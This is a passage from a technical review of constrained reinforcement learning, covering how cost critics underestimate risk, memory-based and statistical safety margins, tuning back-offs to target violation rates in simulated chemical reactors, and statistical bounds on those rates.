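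The limit, an expected cost of 0.01, was also far too low for any of the methods to meet. It allows one collision per thousand episodes, or two in a test of 2,000, and every method exceeded that in every scenario. Li and colleagues set the limit that low to make the agents reduce cost as far as they could. Each policy came from a single training seed. Even for these particular policies, sampling noise could explain the gap between 12 and 18 collisions at the intersection, though not the gap between 12 and SAC-Lag's 33.

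### Adding cost near remembered violations

Gao and colleagues, whose measurements showed that critics underestimate cost, base their margin on states where cost has already occurred. Their method, memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation (MICE), works as follows:

1. Store the states in which the previous iteration's policy incurred a positive cost.
2. Compress each state with a random projection, which roughly preserves distances and speeds up the search.
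3. For each new state, find the ten nearest stored states and compute an added cost from their distances $l_i$:
$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{l_i^2+\xi}},\qquad \xi=0.001.$$
4. Train the cost critic on the recorded cost plus $\beta c^I$, where the factor $\beta$ sets the size of the addition.

The added cost falls steeply with distance from the stored states. Before normalization, it is 3.2 if all ten stored states coincide with the current one, 0.95 at a distance of 0.1, and 0.1 at a distance of 1. So the robot gets a large margin where it recently hit something and almost none elsewhere, which changes the ranking of actions in a way that a fixed offset can't.

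To keep the critic from becoming too pessimistic, the method adjusts $\beta$ after each update $n$:

$$\beta\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\;\gamma^n\Big(\beta-\frac{\eta\,\epsilon_n}{c^I}\Big)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the critic's step size and $\epsilon_n$ is the estimated cost minus the true cost. With $\beta=0.5$, $\eta=0.1$ and $c^I=1$, an overestimate of 2 lowers the term in brackets to 0.3 and an underestimate of 2 raises it to 0.7. The factor $\gamma^n$ then shrinks the result whatever the error is. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is 0.37 at update 100 and 0.007 at update 500. The convergence proof needs this decay, but as the formula stands, the margin disappears even if the critic still underestimates cost.

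The correction needs the true cost, which the algorithm doesn't have, so Gao and colleagues approximate it with the discounted cost along episodes sampled from the current policy. On-policy algorithms collect such episodes anyway, but an off-policy algorithm would need extra ones. The approximation is noisy, and it is least reliable for rare costs such as collisions. A batch without a collision makes a correct cost estimate look too high, which shrinks the margin.

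Their theory confirms that the addition acts as a back-off. After an update, the policy's true cost is at most

$$d-I+\frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $I$ is the expected discounted sum of the added costs, $\varphi$ limits how far one update may move the policy, and $\epsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With their settings of $\varphi=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the last term is 1,400 times $\epsilon$. An $\epsilon$ of only 0.01 adds 14 critic units to a budget of 2.5, so the bound can't tell an engineer how large $I$ should be.

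Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation and four locomotion tasks with a cost limit of 25 and six seeds. In navigation, MICE had far fewer violations during training than the comparison methods, with similar or higher return. In locomotion, it stayed within the limit throughout, as did two methods designed for zero violations, and it achieved higher return than they did. The paper reports learning curves but no table of final values, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

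They also replaced the memory-based addition with constants of 3, 5 and 15. Return fell, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. This supports their claim that MICE does more than make the agent uniformly cautious.

### Which errors each margin covers

| The margin grows with | It covers | It misses |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among critics | Errors from scarce data, as long as the critics differ | Errors that all critics share; chance variation between episodes |
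| Predicted spread of costs | Chance variation that the critic has learned | An underestimated mean; rare costs absent from the data |
| Removal of low quantiles | Part of the underestimate, where predictions vary | Harm for which every quantile is near zero |
| Closeness to stored unsafe states | Underestimates near recent violations | Hazards the robot hasn't met; harm that the cost function doesn't record |

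Whether a spread margin leaves room for critic error depends on what the budget applies to. If the critic underestimates the mean cost by 3 units for the robot with a standard deviation of 8 and a margin of 14, the true expected cost is 14 instead of 11. That is still well within a budget of 25 on expected cost. But if the budget applies to the average of the worst tenth of episodes, the spread already uses the whole margin, and the same error raises that average from 25 to 28.

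## Tuning the limit to a target violation rate

The margins described so far start from something the agent estimates, such as the spread of costs, and the engineer learns the violation rate only afterwards. Chemical engineers often decide first what share of episodes may break a constraint, then measure the actual share in simulation and adjust the limit until the two match.

1. Choose a back-off for each constraint.
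2. Obtain the policy that goes with it, either by retraining or by changing how a trained agent selects its actions.
3. Simulate many episodes and count those that break the true limit, not the tightened one.
4. Raise the back-off if the rate is above the target. Lower it if the rate is well below, because the surplus margin costs reward.
5. Repeat until the rate is close to the target, then test the final policy on new simulations.

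*PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated chemical processes for testing controllers, describes this kind of tightening as a common way to meet a chance constraint, a limit that the process may exceed with at most a stated probability. Its key measure is the joint probability of violation, the chance that an episode breaks any constraint at any time.

The engineer can use the loop without knowing the size or cause of the critic's error. If optimization leads the agent to favor actions whose cost the critic underestimates, the agent also takes those actions in the simulated episodes, and the violation count rises. A margin measured on an earlier policy doesn't account for this change in behavior. But the loop depends on the simulator being right about when violations occur.

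### Limits on a state and limits on a total

In process control, the constraint usually applies to a state at every moment. If a reactor must stay below 420 K, for example, a back-off of 5 K makes the agent aim for 415 K or less. A single reading of 423 K makes the whole batch a violation, however cool the reactor runs afterwards. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) similarly penalizes a harmful impact during training at the moment it happens, so good behaviour elsewhere in the episode can't offset it.

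A budget on expected total cost does allow such offsetting, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) illustrates with a process with a maximum temperature.

An engineer can still run the loop on the robot's budget of 25 by counting the episodes that exceed 25 and adjusting the training limit, but the back-off then has less effect on the violation rate. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 20 in 95% of episodes and 100 in the other 5%, for an average of 24 and a violation rate of 5%. If the engineer lowers the training limit to 20, the agent can comply by reducing the cost of ordinary episodes to 15.8 without changing the costly ones. The violation rate stays at 5%, and the robot earns less reward. The loop would respond by increasing the back-off again. A limit on the average cost of the worst episodes would at least target the costly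 ones.

### Predicting the worst future violation

Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) give the clearest example of the loop in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, where they train agents on two simulated reactors. In one, cyanobacteria produce a pigment over 240 hours, and the agent sets the light and the nitrate inflow 12 times. Nitrate must stay below 800 mg/L, and the ratio of product to biomass may not exceed 11 mg/g. The other is a chemical reactor that runs for four hours, and the agent sets its feed and cooling ten times. Its temperature must stay below 420 K and its volume below 800 L.

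For each constraint $j$ they train a network $G_j$ to predict the worst violation still to come:

$$\hat g_{j,t}=\max_{t'\ge t}\,g_{j,t'},$$

where $g_{j,t}$ is the amount by which the process exceeds the limit at time $t$, negative if it is below. If the reactor's temperatures at four successive steps are 400, 412, 423 and 409 K, the excesses are −20, −8, 3 and −11. The training targets are therefore 3, 3, 3 and −11. At the first step, with the reactor still 20 K below the limit, the network learns that this course of action ends 3 K above it. The targets come from completed episodes and not from the network's own predictions, so errors don't accumulate through bootstrapping as they do in an ordinary cost critic.

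At each step an evolutionary search looks for the action $u$ with the highest predicted reward that satisfies

$$G_j(x,u)+b_j\le 0$$

for every constraint, where $x$ is the current state. With a back-off of 5 K, the agent rejects any action after which the predicted peak exceeds 415 K.

Without a back-off, this rule often allows violations even if the networks are accurate. The reactor's parameters vary at random, so the same action might lead to a peak of 416 K in one batch and 424 K in another. The network learns to predict roughly the typical peak, so an action with a predicted peak of 420 K passes the check but breaks the limit in about half of the batches. The search also tends to pick actions whose predicted peak is too low, which raises the violation rate further.

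During training, the back-offs are negative, which loosens the constraints. For nitrate the back-off starts at −500 mg/L, so the agent may at first plan for concentrations of up to 1,300 mg/L. Each training iteration shrinks the back-off by 0.5%, so it halves about every 138 iterations and is only −0.02 mg/L after all 2,000. This schedule may be meant to keep untrained constraint networks from ruling out useful actions before the agent has tried them. Simmer does the reverse, starting with strict constraints to limit harm during training. Pan and colleagues can start with loose constraints because their agent trains in a simulator.

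### Adjusting the back-off by root-finding

Pan and colleagues describe setting the positive margin after training by adjusting the back-offs, which implies that the networks stay fixed. Two other sentences in the paper leave some doubt. In one, the tuning happens during learning, and in the other, the tightening is part of constructing the constraint networks. But the method doesn't require retraining, because the back-off is part of the rule for choosing actions and changing it immediately changes the agent's behaviour.

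This means each trial takes little compute, but the reward may be lower. The reward network learned from agents that ran close to the untightened limits, so its estimates may be poor for an agent that has to stay well inside them. Retraining might recover some of the lost product.

To find the back-off, they solve

$$\hat F_S(0)-(1-\omega)=0,$$

where $\hat F_S(0)$ is the share of $S=1{,}000$ simulated batches that stay within the limit and $\omega$ is the permitted violation rate. They use Broyden's method, which estimates from earlier trials how the result responds to the back-off and then steps to where the error should vanish. With one back-off, it draws a straight line through two trials. Suppose the target is 10%, a back-off of zero gives 44% violations, and 4 K gives 16%. Each kelvin then removes 7 percentage points, so the next trial is $4+6/7\approx4.9$ K. With several back-offs,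 a matrix of estimated responses replaces the slope, and the method updates the matrix after each trial.

Random error in the simulations makes tuning harder when the target violation rate is low. Suppose two back-offs have true violation rates of 1.2% and 0.8%. With 1,000 batches each, the measured difference has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, which is larger than the true difference of 0.4, so the estimated slope has the wrong sign nearly one time in five. Simulating both back-offs with the same random parameters and starting conditions should reduce this error, because a difficult batch is then difficult for both.

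### Results on the two reactors

Pan and colleagues set the permitted violation rate at 1% for the pigment reactor and at 10% for the chemical reactor, which they considered harder. They compared their agent with nonlinear model predictive control, a standard technique that plans ahead with a process model and replans at every step.

| Reactor | Controller | Batches with a violation | Objective |
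|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment | Agent without back-offs | 82% | 0.169 |
| Pigment | Agent with back-offs | 1% | 0.166 |
| Pigment | Model predictive control | 53% | 0.168 |
| Chemical | Agent without back-offs | 44% | 680 |
| Chemical | Agent with back-offs | 9% | 532 |
| Chemical | Model predictive control | 66% | 714 |

On the pigment reactor, the back-offs removed nearly all violations and reduced the product by 2%. Many of the violations must have been small, since the nitrate curves with and without back-offs look alike except in a close-up near the limit. On the chemical reactor, the back-offs reduced the product by 22%, and the agent still exceeded the temperature limit in one batch out of eleven. The tuning loop can find a back-off that meets a target violation rate, but it can't control how much product is lost as a result.

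The comparison with model predictive control is less informative than it looks because that controller planned with the nominal parameters and had no back-off. It steered the average batch to the limit, so variation between batches put many others over it. A fair comparison would have given the controller tuned back-offs as well.

The 1% applies to each constraint separately. In *Constrained Q-Learning for Batch Process Optimization*, a conference version, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues give the same figures for the pigment reactor and explain that, for simplicity, they tuned each back-off to its own constraint. If each of two constraints fails in 1% of batches, up to 2% of batches can violate at least one. Nitrate never exceeded its limit in the test, so the joint rate was no higher than the rate for the product ratio.

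### Retraining the policy for every candidate

Many agents have no explicit constraint check when they act. A Lagrangian agent's network, for example, outputs an action directly, and the training limit has already shaped its weights. So the engineer has to train a new policy to test each back-off.

Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, do this with a policy-gradient method and search over back-offs with Bayesian optimization. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores of the back-offs tried so far, then picks the next candidate where the predicted score is good or very uncertain. It suits slow, noisy evaluations. To score a candidate, they use simulations to estimate the probability of satisfying all constraints, and take a lower confidence bound instead of the raw estimate.

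A stricter limit can change which errors the agent exploits, which is the central problem with margins. Retraining the agent at each candidate limit accounts for this change, because the measured violation rate includes it. The pilot-run procedure relies on the change being small.

Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, extend the approach to a simulator that is itself uncertain. They fit Gaussian processes, models that predict a value together with its uncertainty, to data from 32 simulated experiments on algae that produce lutein. The agent trains on these models. The back-off for constraint $j$ is

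$$b_j=\xi_j\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\iota_j}{\iota_j}}\;s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is the predicted standard deviation of the constrained quantity, $\iota_j$ the permitted violation probability and $\xi_j$ a factor between 0 and 1. With $\xi_j=1$, the formula follows from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a given mean and variance. That generality makes it very cautious. Mowbray and colleagues permitted a joint violation rate of 0.1% and split it equally among three constraints, so $\iota_j$ is 0.033% and the square root is 55. A back-off of 55 standard deviations would leave most processes with no room to operate. If the quantity were normally distributed, 3.4 standard deviations would be enough, which corresponds to $\xi_j=0.06$.

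They therefore tune $\xi_j$, again by Bayesian optimization with a newly trained policy for each candidate. Each training run starts from the weights of a policy trained without the constraints. The search maximizes

$$(J-0.1\,\sigma_J)\;e^{-U},\qquad U=\big(F_{LB}-(1-\alpha)\big)^2,$$

where $J$ and $\sigma_J$ are the mean and standard deviation of the process objective, $F_{LB}$ is a lower confidence bound on the probability of satisfying all constraints, and $\alpha$ is the permitted violation rate. Petsagkourakis and colleagues had minimized $U$ alone. The combined score is smoother but enforces the target only weakly. A candidate with $F_{LB}=0.90$ misses the target of 0.999 by a wide margin, yet $U$ is only 0.0098 and the score falls by 1%. A gain of slightly over 1% in the objective would make up for it. Mowbray and colleagues note that a constant in the exponent, which they set to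 1, can strengthen the incentive. An engineer with a firm target could instead discard every candidate whose bound misses it.

The tuned policy satisfied every constraint in all 500 simulations of the fitted model and all 500 of the original equations, which stood in for the real process. This was much better than the score required. The policy's objective was 15.29 on the model and 15.23 on the equations. A control plan optimized without accounting for uncertainty reached about 16.7 but met the constraints in only 5% to 7% of runs.

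### Bounding the violation rate

A measured rate of 1% doesn't establish a true rate of 1%. If $k$ of $n$ independent episodes break the constraint, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05.$$

If the true rate were higher than this $p$, a test would produce $k$ or fewer violations less than 5% of the time. For 10 violations in 1,000 episodes, the one-sided 95% bound is 1.7%. So if a tuning loop stops when the measured rate equals a 1% target, the policy's true rate could well be 1.5%.

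With no violations the equation reduces to $(1-p)^n=0.05$, so the bound is about $3/n$. To certify a rate of 1%, an engineer needs at least this many simulations:

| Violations observed | Simulations needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |
| 4 | 913 |

A policy passes a test of 1,000 episodes if it has at most four violations, so its true violation rate must be considerably lower than the target for it to have a good chance of passing. A policy with a true rate of 0.5% passes 44% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.2% passes about 95% of the time. Testing on more episodes reduces the margin needed. With 10,000 episodes, the limit is 83 violations, and a policy with a true rate of 0.7% passes about 95% of the time. Running more simulations is usually better than giving up reward for a larger back-off.

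None of the published results above certifies its own target at this level. Pan and colleagues tuned on 1,000 simulations but calculated the pigment reactor's violation rates from 400. If the 1% rate means 4 violations, the upper bound is 2.3%. For the chemical reactor, a 9% rate measured on 1,000 batches would have an upper bound between 10% and 11%, just over the 10% target. Mowbray and colleagues observed no violations in 500 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.6%, six times their 0.1% target. Certifying that target would take 2,995 runs without a violation.

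Pan and colleagues mention a stricter version of their loop, in which the lower confidence bound on satisfaction, rather than the estimate itself, must reach $1-\omega$. The engineer then aims for at most 4 violations in 1,000 during tuning, instead of 10.

### Why the tuning episodes can't serve as the test

Even that stricter rule loses its guarantee when the engineer applies it to many candidates and keeps one that passes. A policy with a true violation rate of exactly 1% has a 2.9% chance of committing at most 4 violations in 1,000 episodes. If the engineer tests ten such policies separately, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.971^{10}$, or about 25%, far more than the 5% that a 95% bound allows.

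The plain estimate is affected more. A policy that violates the constraint in 1.5% of episodes shows a rate of 1% or less in about 12% of tests. If ten such policies are tested, at least one will show a rate that low about 70% of the time. The best of many checkpoints looks better than it is for the same reason. The effect is weaker in a real search, because the candidates have different true rates and the search doesn't simply keep the luckiest, but it still tends to stop at a candidate whose violation count is low partly by chance.

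The remedy is to freeze the chosen policy and simulate it again with new random numbers, using these episodes only for the final bound. If new simulations would take too much computation, the engineer can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the ten candidates. Each must then pass at the 0.5% level, which allows at most 2 violations in 1,000 episodes instead of 4.

### The cost in simulations

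For the pigment reactor, Pan and colleagues trained for 2,000 iterations of 100 episodes, or 200,000 simulated batches, and each tuning trial added 1,000 batches. On the chemical reactor, their agent took about 0.03 seconds to choose an action, so choosing actions alone would take around five minutes for a trial of 1,000 batches with ten decisions each. Model predictive control took 0.4 seconds per decision. Pan and colleagues accept the longer preparation because the controller then runs faster in operation.

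When each candidate limit needs a new policy, training takes most of the compute. Testing ten candidates for 1,000 episodes each takes 10,000 test simulations and ten training runs. The robot has only one limit to tune, so repeatedly halving the range would be simpler. Four training runs narrow a range of 10 to 25 units to a width of less than one unit. But retraining with a new seed can change the result by more than the last halving does, so the engineer should deploy the policy that passed the test, not a new one trained at the same limit.

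Some methods avoid the outer loop. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue that estimating safety by repeated simulation is slow. Their agent learns a critic for long-term safety and corrects each proposed action before taking it. While safety is at or above the target level, the agent may explore riskier states. When safety falls below the target, the correction allows only actions that should restore it at a minimum rate. In tests on real robot arms, the method reduced safety violations by 65%. However, it again relies on a learned critic, and an engineer still needs separate test episodes to check whether the violation rate meets the target.

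The spacecraft study mentioned above instead ends training episodes at random after violations, with a probability that grows with the violation's severity. When an episode ends this way, the agent forfeits all later reward. The designer sets the maximum probability for each constraint. At a maximum of 1 the constraint is hard, and lower values let the agent recover from mistakes while it learns. A designer with a target violation rate of 1% still has to measure the actual rate, because the maximum is a probability of ending the episode, not a violation rate.

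### What the simulator has to get right

Every bound above applies to the violation rate in the simulator. Suppose the simulated peak temperature varies normally with a standard deviation of 3 K. A 1% violation rate then requires the average peak to be 7.0 K below the limit. If the real standard deviation is 4 K, the real violation rate is 4%. If the standard deviation is right but the real reactor runs 2 K hotter, the rate is nearly 5%. Running more simulations narrows the confidence interval around 1% but does not correct these errors.

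When the target is low, the loop depends especially on the simulator's rare outcomes, which are usually its least tested part. The starting conditions also matter. Mowbray and colleagues warn that their policy will probably do worse from initial states that the training distribution doesn't describe well.

They also point out that reinforcement learning exploits the mathematical form of the model it trains on. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the Gaussian processes are uncertain. This keeps the agent near conditions that the data cover, but it can't help where the model is wrong and its uncertainty is low. In their test, the fitted model and the original equations visibly differed on only one constraint, and for that constraint 99% of the trajectories from the original equations stayed inside the range that the fitted model predicted. This result is encouraging but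 limited, because the same equations had generated the training data and their parameters varied by only 5%, which the paper calls a common lower bound for such processes.

Real batches could confirm the violation rate, but there are rarely enough of them. At ten days per batch, 299 batches of the pigment process would occupy one reactor for more than eight years. Thirty batches take ten months and, if none has a violation, give an upper bound of 9.5% on the violation rate. That is enough to expose a badly wrong simulator but not to confirm a 1% rate.

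## Whether margins hold when cost error grows under optimization

Simulating a finished policy shows how far that policy's cost exceeds the limit. The engineer usually has to choose the back-off earlier, before training has produced the policy. A back-off $b$ is large enough only if

$$b\ge e(\pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy that training selects and $e(\pi^*)$ is its cost error. The average error over all the policies the agent could have learned is a poor guide to $e(\pi^*)$, because training favours policies with high reward, and high reward often comes with cost that the estimate misses.

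### How selection enlarges the error

Suppose $N$ policies all have an estimated cost exactly at the training limit. Their true costs differ from the limit by independent normal errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 units. Reward rises with true cost, since the robot reaches its goals faster by passing closer to the hazards. The agent can't tell the policies apart by estimated cost, so it takes the one with the highest reward, which also has the highest true cost. With $m_N$ again the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, the expected excess over the training limit is

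$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i e_i\big]=2\,m_N.$$

The average excess is about 5.0 units for 100 policies and 7.7 for 10,000. With 100 policies, a margin of 6 units covers the average excess, but the selected policy still exceeds the true budget 13% of the time. With 10,000 policies and the same margin, the selected policy almost always exceeds the budget.

The critic in this model is right on average, so the bias from minimizing over actions would add to the error. An engineer who tested randomly chosen policies would find that a margin of 3.3 covers 95% of them. But it covers the policy that the agent selects from 100 only if all 100 errors are below 3.3, and the probability of that is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%.

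Real training is probably less extreme, because reward depends on much besides hidden cost. If the correlation between reward and error is $\rho$, the expected excess shrinks to $2\rho\,m_N$. For 10,000 policies, a margin of 6 covers this excess if $\rho$ is below 0.78. Similar policies also share most of their errors. If the 10,000 policies fall into 100 groups that each share one error, the agent has only 100 errors to choose from, and the expected excess is 5.0 again. Nobody knows the effective $N$ for a neural network that learns by gradient steps, so we can't use the model to choose $b$.

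### Heavier tails

With normal errors, the excess grows slowly. Going from 100 policies to 10,000 adds 2.7 units, and going on to a million adds another 2.0. An engineer could cover that with a somewhat larger margin. If large errors are more common than the normal distribution allows, the growth can be much faster, even with the same standard deviation of 2:

| Distribution of errors | Expected excess, 100 policies | Expected excess, 10,000 policies |
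|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 6.4 | 12.9 |
| Student's $t$, three degrees of freedom | about 7 | about 35 |

With 10,000 policies, the $t$ distribution requires a margin larger than the whole budget of 25. Pilot runs would rarely reveal the difference in time. Even under the $t$ distribution, 0.7% of policies have an error above 6, so twenty randomly chosen policies would include such a policy only 13% of the time.

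There is some reason to expect heavy-tailed errors. Li, Ruan and Geng argue that unsafe events cascade. A robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to be in a hazardous position shortly afterwards, so a few episodes have very high costs. This describes how costs vary between episodes, but the selection model depends on how errors vary between policies. The first could lead to the second if a critic misses how often cascades start, but their experiments don't measure this.

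Results for learned cost functions show more directly how far a selected policy can exceed its cost limit. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) compared several ways to learn a cost function from labels that accept or reject whole episodes. With the simplest method, agents on the Hopper task ended at an average true cost of 284 against a limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 289. With another method, RLSF, the average was 20.4, within the limit, but the standard deviation was 44.2. Costs can't be negative, so a standard deviation that large means some results were well above 25.

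### Errors that all critics share

A disagreement margin should grow where the critics are unreliable, which might seem to solve the selection problem. Whether it does depends on how much of the error the critics have in common. Write critic $i$'s estimate for a policy as

$$\hat J_i=J_C-s-u_i,$$

where $s$ is the part of the underestimate that all critics share and $u_i$ is the part specific to critic $i$. The error of the critics' mean is $s+\bar u$. In the standard deviation of their predictions, $s$ cancels, because subtracting the same number from every prediction leaves their differences unchanged. If five critics predict 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26, their disagreement is 2.83. If all five have also missed a hazard that adds 6 units, the true cost is 28 instead of 22, and the disagreement is still 2.83.

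Together, this split and the selection model show how large the multiple $k$ of the disagreement would have to be. Suppose the agent has six critics, each with an error standard deviation of 2, and chooses among 10,000 policies purely for hidden cost.

| Correlation between critics' errors | Expected error of the selected policy | Average disagreement | $k$ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
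| 0.5 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.75 | 6.9 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| 0.95 | 7.5 | 0.4 | 19 |

As the correlation rises, the error grows while the margin shrinks. Adding critics hardly helps, because averaging removes only the part of the error that they don't share. At a correlation of 0.75, an unlimited number of critics would reduce the expected error from 6.9 to 6.7. The standard setting of $k=0.5$ is too low in every row, but all these figures are pessimistic because the model assumes that reward tracks hidden cost perfectly.

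No one has published a measurement of this correlation for the methods described here, but their designs mean the critics could easily share errors. In Wu and colleagues' method, the critics learn from the same stored experience, and their training targets all use next actions from the same policy. That policy has learned to prefer actions with a low cost bound, so any underestimates it has found enter every critic's targets. Gao and colleagues blamed correlated critics for the bias that remained when they took the higher of two predictions.

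Pooling the critics' predictions may make the critics more correlated. In COX-Q, the method of Li and colleagues, all critics train on one sorted pool of quantiles. Li and colleagues list this as the method's major limitation, because the critics' gradients may be so correlated that the critics stop differing on actions unlike those in the data. A disagreement margin depends on those differences. COX-Q uses disagreement only to guide exploration, so the caveat doesn't apply directly to its margin. Li and colleagues suggest random priors as one remedy. These add a fixed, untrained network to each critic, which keeps the critics' predictions apart wherever the data don't force them together. Random priors can't reveal an error in the data, such as a cost that the simulator never records.

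### When new data correct the error

The selection model leaves out an important feedback loop. If the agent starts using a shortcut because the critic underestimates its cost, it hits the hazards there, and the critic trains on the recorded collisions. The cost estimate then rises, and the agent has less reason to use the shortcut.

A small calculation shows when this correction is fast enough. Suppose each policy update adds $g$ units to the cost error, the agent makes $m$ updates between batches of new experience, and each batch lets the critic remove a share $f$ of the error. The error then settles into a cycle with a peak of

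$$e_{\max}=\frac{m\,g}{f}.$$

With $g=0.1$ and $f=0.2$, the peak is 0.5 units if the agent collects new data after every update and 10 units if it does so after every 20. A margin of 6 units is enough if the agent collects new data at least every 12 updates. So a fixed margin can hold through any amount of training if the agent collects new data often enough as the policy changes.

This is the strongest reply to the worry that cost error grows under optimization. It applies best to on-policy methods, because any overspend shows up in the next batch of episodes. Wu and colleagues argue something similar for off-policy learning, because their quadratic penalty keeps new data close to the behaviour that matters.

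The bias curves that Li and colleagues published are the broadest evidence on this point. All five off-policy methods they compared build some caution into their cost estimates, including a version of SAC-Lag that uses two cost critics. The critics underestimated cost early in training, but COX-Q's bias then moved to zero on all five navigation tasks. Its underestimate shrank as the policies went through more updates, which shows that optimization does not always make the error grow.

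The curves still leave some doubt about the final policies. They average over many states, so a bias of zero could result from an overestimate in open space cancelling an underestimate near the hazards. Li and colleagues also ran CAL with one network update per environment step, whereas its developers mostly used 20, so the CAL curve may not represent the method as published.

### When the error outruns the data

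The margins in these experiments failed at the start of training, as did the upper bound of Wu and colleagues on the PointButton2 task, where costs are sparse. Critics trained on almost no collisions all predict almost none, so their predictions differ little and the spread each one predicts is small. A margin computed from these predictions is close to zero when the agent most needs it.

Sparse costs also slow the correction. If a policy causes a collision in one episode out of 1,000, only 6% of 64-episode batches contain a collision. In the other 94%, the data match the critic's prediction that the policy is harmless. The share $f$ in the formula is therefore small on average, which makes the peak error large.

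Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from an ablation that compared COX-Q with a version that had no special exploration and one that explored in the style of ORAC. The choice of exploration strongly affected cost during training on the velocity tasks, but all three versions performed about equally on the navigation tasks. One reason is that the reward and cost gradients conflicted there in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, and in fewer than 2% on PointPush1. The other is that underestimation dominated. The paper calls it the main bottleneck when costs are sparse and suggests prioritized replay, which trains more often on experiences that the critic predicted badly. This would raise $f$ without requiring more collisions.

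COX-Q also shows how underestimating cost can affect which new data the agent collects. When a full exploration step would raise the estimated cost above the limit, the algorithm shortens the step to fit the remaining room. Suppose the limit is 10 and the true cost is 8, but the critic estimates 5. The agent has 2 units of room but acts as if it had 5, so it can step two and a half times as far as it should. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their method assumes accurate cost estimates. As a partial safeguard, they adjust the maximum step using the cost measured in recent data, which doesn't depend on the critic.

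Data can also lag because the agent isn't allowed to update its behaviour often. In the advertising test of Wu and colleagues, the deployed policy stayed fixed for a week at a time, so an underestimate of cost could cause violations for a week before new data could correct it.

With a fixed dataset, nothing corrects errors in the cost estimate during training. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore separate the cost estimate from the search for reward. Their cost critic learns the lowest future cost attainable after each action, regardless of which policy earns the most reward. The agent may then take only actions whose estimated minimum cost fits the remaining budget. Because the critic doesn't follow the reward-seeking policy, the policy can't start a cycle in which the critic's errors grow. But the agent still selects for reward among the allowed actions, so if the critic wrongly allows a few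 dangerous actions and those earn the most reward, the agent has a reason to choose them. The method limits this risk by learning only from actions in the dataset.

### Changing the amount of optimization

A direct test would fix the margin, vary only the number of policy updates, and measure the cost error of each resulting policy. Wu and colleagues came close to this when they trained CAL and the other off-policy methods with 1, 10 and 20 updates per environment step on Hopper and PointButton2. The other methods didn't satisfy the constraints any better with more updates, and Wu and colleagues count the ability to use many updates among CAL's advantages.

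This is mildly reassuring, since CAL's margin held with twenty times as many updates. It doesn't settle the question, because each update trained the critics as well as the policy. Extra critic training may have reduced the error while extra policy training increased it, and the experiment shows only the net effect. CAL's margin also depends on disagreement among the critics, so the back-off could change even though $k$ stayed fixed.

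Li and colleagues limited CAL to one update per step for the opposite reason, to keep it from becoming too conservative on tasks with sparse costs. So heavier training on the same data doesn't always make a method more likely to exceed its budget. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to vary the number of policy updates while keeping the number of critic updates constant.

### Harm that the cost function leaves out

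More data can correct a critic only if the recorded costs are right. Suppose the robot makes 40 trips per episode and can take one of three routes. The fastest passes the hazards and does one unit of harm per trip, which the cost function records. The next fastest passes some lamps and does two units of harm, which the cost function ignores. The slowest is harmless. The robot uses the hazard route as often as the limit allows and the lamp route for the rest:

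| Training limit | Trips past hazards | Trips past lamps | Recorded cost | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 15 | 25 | 55 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 80 |

Each unit of back-off adds one unit of harm, because it moves a trip from the hazards to the lamps. The cost critics may all be perfectly accurate here, so they agree, and the policy meets its limit in simulation. Tuning the limit to a violation rate doesn't help if the simulator counts violations with the same cost function.

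A back-off doesn't always increase the unrecorded harm. If the lamps stand next to the hazards, a stricter limit keeps the robot away from both, so the unrecorded harm falls along with the recorded cost. The engineer needs to know whether lowering the recorded cost reduces the unrecorded harm or increases it, and can't learn this from the recorded cost alone.

Low and colleagues give the example of a designer who assigns a cost to the time a car spends outside its lane. Leaving the lane slowly to avoid a pothole is acceptable, but the same deviation at high speed on a clear road is not. A fixed cost and threshold treat both alike, so any limit $b$ strict enough to prevent the dangerous deviations also penalizes the sensible ones.

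### Cost functions learned from comparisons

An agent with a learned cost function optimizes against a model that may have unintended errors. Li, Ruan and Geng provide unusually clear evidence about such errors because they knew the true cost and hid it from the agent. The limit on the learned cost was zero. "Standard" refers to the Bradley–Terry model, and "dead zone" to their own version of that model, with the setting $\delta$.

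| Task and true limit | Learned cost, standard | True cost, standard | Model accuracy, standard | True cost, dead zone | Model accuracy, dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 0.12 | 27.0 | 85% | 18.5 | 87% |
| Push, 35 | 1.62 | 41.9 | 84% | 34.9 | 86% |
| Button, 40 | −0.51 | 50.8 | 82% | 37.5 | 80% |

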